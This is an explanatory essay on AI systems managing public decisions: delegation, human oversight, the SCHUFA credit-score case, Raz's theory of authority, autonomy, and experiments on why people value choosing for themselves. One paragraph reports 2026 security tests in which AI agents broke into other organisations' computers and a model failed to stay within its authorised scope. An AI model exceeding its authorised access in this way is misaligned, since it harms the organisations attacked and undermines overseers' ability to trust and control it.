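# AI management of human affairs: human agency, local autonomy and global optimisation

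## What it means for an AI system to manage people's affairs

AI management is a standing arrangement in which an automated system decides, formally or in practice, who gets which goods, duties or permissions. Drivers are subject to it when software decides which streets traffic will use, and loan applicants are subject to it when their loans depend on a computed score. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) lists criminal justice, tax auditing, public health, social services and immigration among the public services that now rely on machine learning (software that finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following instructions written by a programmer) and related techniques.

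Some critics of these arrangements object that the systems make mistakes. Others hold that people would lose something even if a system decided well, because they would no longer run their own workplaces, services or cities. A related dispute concerns global optimisation, in which one system chooses everyone's actions or rules jointly to do best on a single measure. Anyone who wants the gains from this has to weigh them against the freedom of people and communities to settle their own affairs.

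Most AI management begins with delegation, in which one party gives another the power to decide something it could have decided itself. A council delegates when it hands school admissions to an AI system. Parents never had the power to allocate places, so they have delegated nothing and are now subject to a different decision-maker. Arguments that defend delegation as a free choice therefore fit the council much better than the parents.

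To manage people, an AI system must also have a standing role covering future cases. If a planner runs a model once, reads the output and discards it, the model is not managing anyone.

### Tools, fixed rules and takeovers

A navigation app that shows a driver three routes informs her, and she picks one. If the city lets the same software open and close lanes, the software manages her journey because its output now binds her, though the code may be identical. The line between informing and managing is not sharp. Lazar's term "Automatic Authorities" covers systems that substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what options they face, so it includes search engines and chatbots. He has good reason to define it so broadly, because whoever ranks search results has some power over the people who read them. AI management is a narrower notion. It applies when the output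 binds people, as when a system assigns a child to the wrong school and the parent cannot simply choose another. Someone who gets slanted search results can still look elsewhere.

A parking machine that sells at most two hours applies a rule that a council wrote, and a driver who dislikes the rule knows whom to blame. Lazar suggests that pre-programmed rules of this sort may be no more than a tool of power, and that people are really subject to whoever put the system in place. He thinks a system may itself exercise power when its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale beyond the effective control of its designers and operators. His rough test is whether the system can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not effectively controlled by any other agent. He adds that passing the test does not make a system conscious or a moral agent.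 Readers may still doubt that software "could have done otherwise" in any interesting sense, but even if they are right, a council that uses a learned system has in practice voted for a goal rather than for the rule, which the system produces.

AI management also differs from a takeover by a machine with its own aims. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets that possibility aside and studies something more mundane that already exists. Danaher adapts the term "algocracy" from the sociologist Aneesh to mean a system of government organised around computer algorithms. Algorithms shape what people can do in an algocracy, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy. The three can overlap. For example, an ordinary government office can use an algorithmic system that officials bought and could, at least on paper, switch off.

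### Who decides when a person stays in the loop

Danaher borrows from the debate about military drones a set of labels for how far people take part. Applied to a tax office, they come out roughly as follows. With a human in the loop, software ranks tax returns by the likelihood of evasion, and no audit begins until an officer opens it. With a human on the loop, the software opens audits and sends notices by itself while an officer watches and can cancel any of them. With humans out of the loop, audits begin and penalties fall due with no officer watching or able to step in. (Danaher's own middle case is looser. His system issues recommendations, arrest warrants or summonses automatically, but people still choose whether to carry them out, which by the drone definitions looks closer to a human in the loop.)

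The labels record who is entitled to act, but they are a poor guide to who decides, as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) showed. In that case, heard by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a woman referred to as OQ had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed negative information about her to the lender. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors and their weights. It also maintained that it merely informed its clients, who made the decisions.

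Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent. If the bank made the decision, as SCHUFA claimed, SCHUFA's scoring fell outside the article. The German court that referred the case doubted this account because the score normally determines whether and how SCHUFA's client will deal with the applicant. The court also saw a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had produced the score and the bank did not have the information to do so. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, relying on the referring court's finding that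 a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" where the score is insufficient.

A high rate of agreement is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the system's recommendations are settling matters. An officer who checks each file and accepts nearly every recommendation because nearly every one is right is still deciding. A recommendation settles the matter when the person who receives it would usually have followed it even if it had been wrong. Suppose one tax officer gets ten flagged returns a day, with the reasons for each, and another gets four hundred scores without reasons. Their formal powers may be the same, but only the first is in a position to disagree. Danaher argues that when nobody can put a system's workings into words, people may remain in or on the loop and yet be ill-equipped to second-guess its output. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts goods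 wherever there is shelf space, so that very different products lie side by side. A worker can understand the purpose of this and still be unable to find an item without the algorithm's directions.

Lawmakers have begun to write the difference into law. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the UK's reformed rules on automated decisions do not apply if a human reviews the decision and has discretion to alter it, but rubber-stamping does not count as review. In a draft impact assessment, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

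### Agency, autonomy and self-government

Agency here means the capacity to act for one's own reasons and so affect what happens. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the word more broadly, dividing agency into seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, choosing, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. On their account, a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner have a little agency, and an organised group of people can be an agent in its own right. They call the last capacity "autonomy", and a driverless car can have a good deal of it. Personal autonomy, by contrast, means governing one's own life by one's own values and judgements, and it is what people fear losing when they worry about software running their lives.

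A person can have agency without personal autonomy. For example, a man raised in a sect that punished every question may plan, bargain and rise through its ranks, but he lacks autonomy because the values he serves are the elders'. Delegation can have the opposite effect, expressing personal autonomy while reducing agency. A woman who dislikes dealing with money and, after thinking it over, hands all of it to an adviser is governing her life by her own values, but she no longer acts in financial matters.

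Local autonomy is the authority of a person, group or community to settle matters within its own domain. A village with full control of its only school has local autonomy, and may use it to put every child through a single religious curriculum whatever the families think. Residents of a city district may live exactly as they please and still lack local autonomy because a distant ministry decides where their buses stop. Collective self-government, which Lazar calls collective self-determination, requires that the people who live under common rules also shape them. A town under a hereditary mayor, free of outside interference, has local autonomy without collective self-government. In a democracy whose national parliament settles every local question, people govern themselves collectively but their towns have no local autonomy.

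The complaint that AI management "takes away our agency" can mean several things, and the same system may reduce one kind of agency while increasing another. For example, a national traffic system might leave a town with no say over its streets while giving each resident more time to spend as they choose.

### Objections that remain when the system works

Many objections to AI management are contingent because they depend on how the system performs. For example, the system may make errors, treat some groups worse than others, or serve its owner at the public's expense. Each of these is a reason to repair or refuse that particular system. A non-contingent objection applies even if the system works well. The difference can be subtle. The objection that a system serves its owner at the public's expense is contingent, but the objection that its owner could make it do so at any time, and nobody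 could stop him, may hold however well he behaves.

Philosophers isolate the second kind by assuming that the AI works well. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that has discovered a "magical decision box", which takes goals and constraints and returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it significantly outperforms human experts and have found no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra considers five objections to using it: people may need political activity to flourish, legitimacy may require participation, machines may be incapable of morality, nobody can see the reasons for a decision, and nobody is clearly accountable for it. He concludes that none of them defeats the proposal, provided there are controls and backups and people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals. However, he places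 the loss of freedom outside the scope of his article and considers agency and autonomy only in part, so he leaves open the objection that many opponents of AI management would put first.

Lazar does consider freedom. He argues that power some people exercise over others raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when its ends are good. Good ends may outweigh these objections, but only proper procedures and properly authorised decision-makers can fully answer them. In his example, health authorities wanted phones to help trace contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic, and depended on a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that this choice belonged to the public health authorities of democracies,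 whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

Arguments of this form also appear well outside city government. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* disputes Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's claim that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans, because machines cannot act for the right reasons. Danaher argues that opaque public decisions lack legitimacy, and *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity does not remove legitimacy by itself. Granting that a system works well prevents an objector from relying on the system's failures, but it does not make the objection sound.

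Contingent objections deserve attention because people suffer from actual errors and the claim that "the system decides better" needs proof. Sætra says that his own case fails if the claim is false. But anyone who objects only to errors and bias has to withdraw the objection once engineers have removed them. Non-contingent objections are harder to answer because they would remain even if the system made no errors and had no bias, and because no performance test can settle them. A trial can measure how many minutes a traffic system saves, but not how many minutes would make up for a town losing its say over its own streets.

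### A city and four decisions

The running example is a hypothetical city whose council is offered a single AI system to handle four decisions that officials and councillors now make.

| Decision | What the system would settle | What the example assumes it does better |
|---|---|---|
| Routing traffic | Signals, speed limits, open lanes and the routes vehicles take | Shorter average journeys and fewer casualties |
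| Flagging benefit claims | Which claimants the investigators look into | More wrongly paid claims found, fewer honest claimants under suspicion |
| Allocating school places | Which child goes to which school | More children at a school their family ranked highly, with less travel |
| Setting the budget | How much money each service receives | More progress on the council's stated goals for the same spending |

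These gains are assumed, and they go beyond the evidence. For traffic, Sætra thinks it likely that AI could improve on static speed limits if the aims are good flow and few casualties. The closest example to the budget in his article is an "AI economist" that found, in a simulation, tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality. The gains for benefit claims and school places are assumed for convenience, with no evidence offered here. The example also assumes that the data are sound, that the system is no more biased than the present staff, and that the supplier does not tilt the results. It does not assume that everyone gains, since average journey times can fall while some drivers sit in traffic longer than before. It also leaves open for which of the four decisions, if any, the council keeps an official in the loop.

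A flag on a benefit claim does not stop a payment by itself. Its effect depends on what investigators do with it, much as the effect of SCHUFA's score depended on the banks. Sætra wants people to set the goals and the machine to find the means. That division more or less works for traffic, although someone must still decide how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one injury. It is harder to apply to the budget, because it is hard to see where the goals would end and the means begin. A council that could tell the system how many hours of library opening are worth an hour of home care, and so on for every service, would already have done most of the budgeting.

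## The case for letting a better judge decide

The case for handing the council's four decisions to the system rests on four premises.

1. People should judge a way of making decisions at least partly by its results.
2. The system gets better results than the officials and councillors who decide now.
3. People therefore act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the system than if they decide for themselves.
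4. Nothing about deciding for oneself outweighs this gain.

If all four are true, the council should delegate and residents should go along with what the system decides. The argument is instrumental, because it values a decision-maker only as a means to good decisions.

Hardly anyone denies that results matter. Danaher points out that caring only about procedure might mean accepting a process that treated everyone with respect and let them take part but clearly led to a bad decision, while caring only about results might mean accepting cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts. Danaher judges procedures on both counts. The argument for delegation is compatible with this view, but if results are only part of what matters, better results justify delegation only if nothing outweighs them.

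### Evidence that systems decide better

The classic evidence comes from psychology. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl compared predictions that clinicians made by judgement with predictions made mechanically from a formula or statistical table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces part of Meehl's 1996 preface, which describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) by Grove and colleagues. Clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent of its 136 comparisons, which came from many fields. The rest include ties as well as wins for the formulas, and the count does not measure how large the margins were. The result is still lopsided, and it does not depend on recent AI.

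The evidence from medical diagnosis is less favourable to scoring rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) examined rules that doctors can use to decide whether a patient has a disease. In the limited studies available, the rules rarely did better than clinicians' own judgement. Usually one method missed fewer cases of disease while the other classified more people as not having it. No rule did both in any comparison. The studies applied the rules independently of the clinicians, so the results might differ for doctors who use a rule to support their own judgement.

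This matters for the city's benefit claims because the example assumes that the system both finds more wrongly paid claims and puts fewer honest claimants under suspicion. The medical review did not find that kind of improvement on both errors at once. If the system reduced one error only by increasing the other, someone would have to decide how many honest claimants the city may investigate to catch one more overpayment, and better prediction can't settle that question.

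Even so, there are reasons to expect gains in public administration. Danaher observes that tax agencies are often short of staff, and that individual officers cannot always see connections between separate sets of financial data. An algorithm can search all of them without tiring and recommend audits. This makes an improvement plausible, but someone still has to measure it.

It is hard to measure whether a new system judges better than officials do, because officials often see only the outcomes of the cases they acted on. Suppose investigators opened 1,000 of last year's 10,000 claims and found 200 overpayments. A new system, run on the same 10,000, picks out 1,000 claims, of which the investigators opened only 400. Nobody knows how many of the other 600 were overpaid. The engineers could assume that unopened claims resemble opened ones with the same entries on the form, but they might then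 credit the system with catching overpayments that never happened. An investigator may have left a claim unopened because a phone call had cleared up a discrepancy, and the form would not show that.

Courts face the same problem with bail. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have returned for trial if released. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can partly solve this by studying lenient judges, who release some defendants that stricter colleagues would have jailed. A benefits office can solve it more easily by checking a random sample of all claims and comparing how the investigators and the system would each have done on it.

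For school places, the council can count how many children each method places in a school their family ranked highly. Traffic engineers can compare journey times and casualties before and after a change, although weather and roadworks will make the comparison less reliable. The budget is much harder to assess, because councillors who disagree about what a library is worth will also disagree about whether the system's budget was better than theirs. Evidence that the system predicts well elsewhere therefore does little to show that it would budget well.

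### Whether automation protects minorities

Supporters of automation claim that it gets better results, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whose argument Danaher discusses, thinks it can also be fairer. Zarsky's case concerns profiling in policing and counter-terrorism. Officials should single people out only if they are more likely to commit a crime, but officials with implicit biases (prejudices they may not know they have) will single out members of some minorities without good grounds. A system that leaves less to officials' discretion could protect those people. Zarsky also suggests that members of the majority may dislike automated profiling because they can count on human officers, but not on a machine, to be biased in their favour. That might explain some of the unease, but it does not answer the objections, which members of a minority could raise too.

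Danaher does not endorse Zarsky's argument, because bias can enter through the design. To build an algorithm, people translate a task into steps and the steps into code, and their prejudices can affect the result at either stage. Bias can also come from the data. If investigators used to open far more claims from one district, their files will contain more overpayments from that district, even if people elsewhere were overpaid just as often. A system that learns from the files may then send investigators back to the same district, and each overpayment they find there will seem to confirm that the system was right.

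Danaher thinks that designers who watch for bias may be able to reduce it. Software has an advantage over an officer here, because an auditor can run the same claim through a program twice, changing only the address, and compare the scores. An officer would remember the first file. But the advantage exists only if the auditor has access to the program and the council acts on what she finds. The fairness argument therefore supports a system that somebody has tested this way much more strongly than one whose supplier refuses to let auditors examine it.

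### Raz's service conception of authority

Even if the system does decide better, it does not obviously follow that anyone should do what it directs. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that a rational person has an inviolable duty to act on her own moral assessment whenever she acts. If he is right, nobody should do something simply because an authority ordered it, however wise the authority is. Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that an authority's right to direct people comes from the service it does them.

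The central claim is the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes from an earlier book by Raz. One party normally has authority over another person if that person is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. These reasons can go beyond what she wants. A resident has reason to pay her fair share towards common services even if she doesn't feel like it, and a tax authority helps her by working out an efficient and fair system. Raz also thinks that an authority can often coordinate people who could not do so themselves, which matters a good deal for traffic.

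Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should also base the content of its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A system that flagged the claimants least likely to appeal would violate this requirement even if it recovered more money than any other.

Authority of this kind covers only the people who would do better by following it, and only the matters on which they would do better. An investigator who spots forged payslips more reliably than the system does has no reason of this sort to defer to it about them. For the same reason, Raz doubts that states have all the authority they claim. The city's supplier would face a similar difficulty if it offered its system as a single package, because a good record on traffic would not give the system authority over the budget.

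### Why the directive replaces one's own reasons

According to Raz's pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it covers, unlike advice, which people usually weigh together with the other things they know. The directive gives a person a reason to do what it requires and an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, quotes his remark that exclusionary reasons prevail by "winning not by weight but by kind". Raz compares the authority to a judge who has heard both sides. Once the judge has ruled, the parties cannot bring the same dispute back to court.

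Arithmetic helps to explain why anyone would accept something so strong. Suppose an investigator and the system each judge whether the same 100 claims were paid correctly. She is right about 70, the system is right about 85, and they disagree about 25. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the system is right in 20 and the investigator in 5. If she overrules it every time they disagree, the number of correct judgements falls to her own 70. If she overrules it only when she feels sure, and is right in three cases out of eight, the total is 83, still below the 85 the system gets alone. Overruling the system improves the total only if she is right more than half the times she does it.

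*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses a similar argument about belief. On the view it calls "AI Preemptionism", when an AI system reliably tracks the truth, its user should replace her own reasons with its verdict instead of adding the verdict to them. Lange finds the argument from a good track record particularly compelling for a layperson who has no view of her own or whose reasons conflict. But believing a system is different from obeying it. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) uses Raz's distinction between a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, and a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. An investigator may believe a score that marks a claim as probably overpaid and still wonder whether she ought to investigate it.

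Critics object that it is irrational to ignore the facts of the case in front of you. Raz replies that a person can watch for cases in which the rule plainly fails and otherwise follow it without deliberating. This works when the errors are glaring, as when the system flags a claimant for not declaring wages that are on the first page of his form, but it helps less with errors that an investigator only half suspects. The arithmetic also supports pre-emption only for people who cannot tell when they are right to disagree with the system. An investigator who has visited the claimant at home may be able to tell, if the system has no record of what she saw.

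An authority's directives exclude other reasons only within its remit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the fact that the assigned task is dangerous. Anyone who relies on an AI system therefore needs it to stay within its remit.

Events in 2026 gave people grounds to doubt that AI systems will always stay within their authorised limits. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved a planned release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These failures matter more for software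 with live control of traffic signals than for a system that can only return a list of claims, which has few ways to do anything comparable. The failures are evidence against trusting a system with wider powers just because it is good at its task.

### Applying the conception to benefit claims

For the investigator, the flagging of benefit claims fits Raz's account well. She already has reason to find overpayments and to leave honest claimants alone, and if the list helps her do both, the normal justification thesis supports following it. The list replaces her hunch that a claimant sounded evasive on the phone, but if he is in hospital this week, she still has a reason to postpone the interview.

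An honest claimant, by contrast, gets no direct benefit from being flagged and having to hand over six months of bank statements. As a resident, she may have reason to want the city to spend public money correctly and to put up with her fair share of the checking. If so, complying helps her act on that reason. But this justification relies on what she owes to others, and she can accept that obligation while denying that the system shares out the checks fairly.

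The philosopher Stephen Darwall doubts that someone gains authority over us just because we would do better by following them. In his example, a client would do better by following his financial adviser's instructions. He may be foolish to ignore them, but he is not accountable to her for doing so, and she has no standing to demand that he comply. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow directives even if nobody has a right to her obedience. He could also say that the adviser's recommendations are conditional, because the client is free not to pursue money. That second reply does not help a claimant much, because she cannot opt out of dealing with the benefits office as the client can opt out of getting richer.

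Thomas Christiano gives a more troubling example, in which the Nazis ask a man named George to run a chemical weapons factory. George opposes them, and accepts because he would run the factory worse than anyone else they could appoint. By following their orders he slows weapons production, which is what he has reason to do. The normal justification thesis then seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which is absurd. Nathan Adams would add that an authority must be sufficiently trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with issuing directives. A council can recognise that responsibility, but it is hard to see how a program that scores claims could. On this view the system would have to get its authority from the council, however accurate it was. Lazar likewise demands properly authorised decision-makers.

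Raz himself requires that people be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, whether an authority meets his conditions. Placani argues that they often cannot. She worries that the normal justification thesis shows only that it makes sense to act as if an authority were legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar complaint from Darwall by saying that, for Raz, a duty to obey just is a reason of the right kind to obey. Placani's worry about "right reason" is harder to dismiss, because Raz never fully explains what right reason is, so people with different values will disagree about whether an authority brings them closer to it.

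People can know that an opaque AI system does better without knowing how it works, provided somebody publishes a record of its results. The office could produce one for benefit claims from its random sample. That would also ease a tension that Placani takes from another critic, Margaret Martin. Raz seems to want people to keep assessing whether the authority improves on their own judgement while they refrain from acting on the reasons it has replaced. An investigator can do both by following the list day to day and checking the system's record against the sample every few months. No such record is available for the budget, so residents could hardly know that the system had authority over it.

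### Choosing a career

Under Raz's independence condition, even an authority that would decide better than people would themselves has power only over matters where conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a team of government psychologists could direct Alf towards better friendships than he would form himself, but it would still be better for him to choose his friends using his own imperfect understanding.

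Many matters pass this test easily. Placani imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who does not care about slides loses nothing by letting the board decide, though she might if the decision were an important exercise of her autonomy. Choosing which claims to open is similar for most investigators, because they do not shape their own lives through that choice.

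Choosing a career is more like choosing friends. Suppose the city's careers office acquires a system that predicts, better than school-leavers can, which work they will find satisfying by their own standards. It directs a student who wants to be a carpenter to become a surveyor. The normal justification thesis favours the system, because she would probably do better by following it. The dependence thesis is no obstacle, because the prediction uses her own standards. If the directive pre-empted her reasons, she would have to set aside her love of working with wood because the system had already taken it into account.

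The independence condition lets her believe the prediction, treating the system as a theoretical authority, and become a carpenter anyway. But the condition depends on whether choosing for herself matters more than the gain from following the system, so it does not exclude every career choice from the system's authority. If the system predicted that wood dust would destroy her lungs within five years, the gain might matter more.

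How large it would have to be is unclear. As Placani notes, Raz concedes that deciding for oneself and conforming to reason may be incommensurate, meaning that no common measure ranks one above the other. In that case, he concedes, it is undetermined whether a person is subject to the authority. To show that nothing outweighs the system's better results, its supporters would need to explain what the student loses if she becomes a surveyor because the system told her to.

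## What a person loses when good decisions are made for them

Suppose the careers office's system chooses the student's flat, her holidays and the evening class where she meets most of her friends, as well as her job. Everything it picks suits her, and she is healthy, busy and content. Philosophers disagree about what personal autonomy is, so they would disagree about whether she governs her own life and what she has lost.

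### Endorsement, authorship and social relations

Some philosophers hold that people are autonomous when they endorse the motives they act on. Harry Frankfurt separated first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. He put most weight on second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. Frankfurt described one drug addict who hates his craving, and so takes the drug against his own will, and another who is just as addicted but glad of the craving.

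Frankfurt was writing about free will, and Gerald Dworkin used a similar structure for autonomy. In Dworkin's early version, a person is autonomous if she identifies with her motives and came to do so with "procedural independence", meaning that nobody manipulated or deceived her or otherwise interfered with her ability to reflect. He later dropped the requirement that she identify with her motives, and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

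The student may well be autonomous by this standard. Her arranged life is her own if she thinks about her habit of following the system and approves of it without having been manipulated into approving. Her approval would not count if the system had spent two years showing her stories about miserable carpenters, but it would feel the same to her, so she might be unable to tell which had happened. Software with enough information to arrange her life well probably also has enough to make her like the arrangement.

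Raz's theory is more demanding. In *The Morality of Freedom* he describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives, which they shape through successive choices. They need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates inadequate options with a man trapped in a pit, who has enough food and can decide when to eat or whether to scratch his ear, but can decide nothing important. He also imagines a woman on a desert island hunted by a fierce animal. All her decisions matter, since one mistake would kill her, and she has no attention left for anything else.

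If the student could turn down surveying and find work as a carpenter, she has options. If builders now hire only the people the system sends them, she is closer to the man in the pit, though much more comfortable. Even with every option open, she has done little to shape her own life if she has never chosen one. Raz thinks a life can be good without autonomy, but he argues that people need it to do well in societies whose institutions assume that they choose their own work, homes and partners. If AI systems managed a society for generations, its institutions might stop assuming this, and Raz's argument would then give its members less reason to choose for themselves.

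Relational theorists object that these accounts focus too much on the individual. Their milder claim, which few philosophers would deny, is that people develop the ability to reflect through upbringing, schooling and friendship. Marina Oshana makes the stronger claim that being autonomous partly consists in one's standing among other people, including real authority over one's own affairs. On her view, a slave who endorses his slavery is not autonomous, because someone else has final authority over how he lives. The student's approval is therefore not enough to make her autonomous. She must also be able to overrule the system, and her family, landlord and employer must treat her refusal as a decision rather than a fault to report to the careers office. Critics reply that this view also denies autonomy to a monk who has freely vowed obedience, and Oshana's defenders have to accept that or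 explain how he differs from the slave.

Dworkin, Raz and Oshana would all object to a system that manipulated the student. They would find it harder to agree about an honest system whose advice she could refuse but never does. Deciding whether to call her "autonomous" may not be the best way to find out what, if anything, she has lost.

### Scanlon's reasons for wanting a choice

In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) asks why people want what happens to them to depend on how they choose among alternatives, and he gives three kinds of reason.

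The instrumental reason is that a person's choice is often a good guide to what will suit her. A diner likes a menu because she usually enjoys what she orders. Choosing helps her more the better she knows the food and her own tastes. The representative reason, which Scanlon first called "demonstrative", is that some results mean more when they express the chooser's own taste, judgement or feeling. A man wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even if a shop assistant has a better eye for scarves. The symbolic reason applies where people normally decide a matter for themselves. Taking that decision away from someone marks her as incompetent or of lower standing, as when parents choose a husband for a grown woman in a society where women choose their own.

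A perfect predictor removes the instrumental reason for choosing for oneself. If an app always orders the dish a diner would enjoy most, she will not enjoy her meal more by choosing it herself. The designers must still decide whether the app should predict what she would order or what she would enjoy, since these can differ. Some preferences also form only when a person tries things. A student may learn that she wants to be a carpenter by spending a summer in a workshop and hating a summer in an office. If a predictor foresaw this and chose carpentry for her, she would not have reached that conclusion herself.

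The representative reason for making a choice oneself still applies when an app predicts that choice correctly. Suppose the app works out exactly which scarf the husband would have chosen and sends it to his wife. She receives the same scarf, but he spent no time thinking about her. A defender of the app could say that the scarf still reflects his feelings, since the prediction relied on them. The scarf does show what he is like, but he didn't choose it for her, and she would probably mind if she found out.

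The symbolic reason still applies in some cases. If the careers office overruled only one student in her year, she could fairly take it as an insult. If it chose everyone's career, it would not rank her below her classmates, though they might all resent the implication that they could not be trusted to choose. According to *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Tom Walker considers the symbolic reason particularly important in healthcare. A patient who would accept whatever her doctor recommended may still object if he decides without asking her.

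Some evidence suggests that people do not simply want software that chooses as they would. *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises a project with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer in which people could delegate choices between lotteries. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). Noticeably fewer delegated to one that used their earlier choices to predict what they would choose. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for the difference. People may hand over a calculation more readily than a matter of taste, or they may have doubted that the software had identified their preferences correctly.

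### What people pay to keep control

Economists have tried to measure how much people value deciding for themselves, apart from any better result it brings. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The experimenters separately asked participants how likely each answer was to be right, to distinguish a wish for control from overconfidence. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions. The participants did so in 64.9 percent, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, also found that people kept control at a material cost.

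In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), fifty participants repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes, one of which won £10 or avoided a £10 loss. The winning shape was random, so nobody could expect to do better than 50 percent. Participants could instead pay an algorithm to choose, after seeing its success rate and fee. Delegating was the better bet in half the rounds, but they delegated in only about 29 percent. They chose for themselves in nearly half of the rounds where they should have delegated, but delegated in only about 5 percent of the rounds where they should have chosen for themselves. This cost them roughly 70 pence a decision on average. Overestimating their own skill did not explain their reluctance to delegate, and they seem to have known they were losing money.

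The representative reason can hardly explain these results, because choosing between two meaningless shapes expresses nothing about the person who chooses. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* attributes such behaviour to a wish to be the author of what happens. It cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose subjects were unwilling to use algorithms that far outperformed them unless they could slightly affect the result. If a small effect is enough, the wish is easy to satisfy and easy to exploit. The careers office could give the student a slider that shifted her job recommendations by one percent, and she might go away feeling that she had chosen.

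Dislike of machines does not seem to be the main cause. In the hiring and forecasting experiments in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), people delegated too little to both AI and human agents, even after learning that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Hüholt (2026) reports the same preference in a moral decision. So a human careers adviser who chose the student's job for her might meet at least as much resistance as the software does.

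The experiments show that many people want control and will give up some money for it. This does not show that control is worth having, since people also pay for things that harm them, such as cigarettes. Habit may also explain part of the effect, because participants in the experiment with shapes had chosen for themselves for 120 rounds before anyone offered them an adviser.

### Mill and Nozick on doing things oneself

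John Stuart Mill gives a reason to value deciding for oneself even if nobody enjoyed it. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argues that people exercise perception, judgement, self-control and moral preference only when they make choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, grow through use. Someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate. Mill grants that such a person might follow a good path and avoid harm, but asks what his worth as a human being would then be. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace people with automatons, even ones that could build houses, grow corn and try legal cases.

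One argument for letting people make their own decisions is that those who do not choose become bad at choosing. This psychological claim might be false of some kinds of help, since a good system could set people exercises, as a piano teacher does. A second argument, which would apply even to a perfect system, is that using one's judgement is part of living well, so a person who never uses it misses something even if her judgement stays sharp.

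Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that keeps a person floating in a tank with electrodes in her brain and gives her any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not invent. He then imagined a result machine, which produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced herself.

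AI management is much more like the result machine than the tank. The student's flat and friends are real, and if the system found her daughter a good school, the daughter would really learn to read. Nozick objected that such machines would live people's lives for them, but this bothers people only in some matters. Hardly anyone would mind if the machine filled the potholes or cured a child's leukaemia, because people don't need to have done those things themselves. Bringing up a child or learning the violin is different, because much of the point is doing it yourself.

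A sceptic can answer that people refuse these machines because they like the life they already have. To test this, suppose instead that someone learns she has been in the tank all along and may now leave for a real life she knows nothing about. Many people would hesitate. If the same person would refuse both to enter the tank and to leave it, her refusals are evidence of attachment to the familiar, and we can learn little from them about the value of reality.

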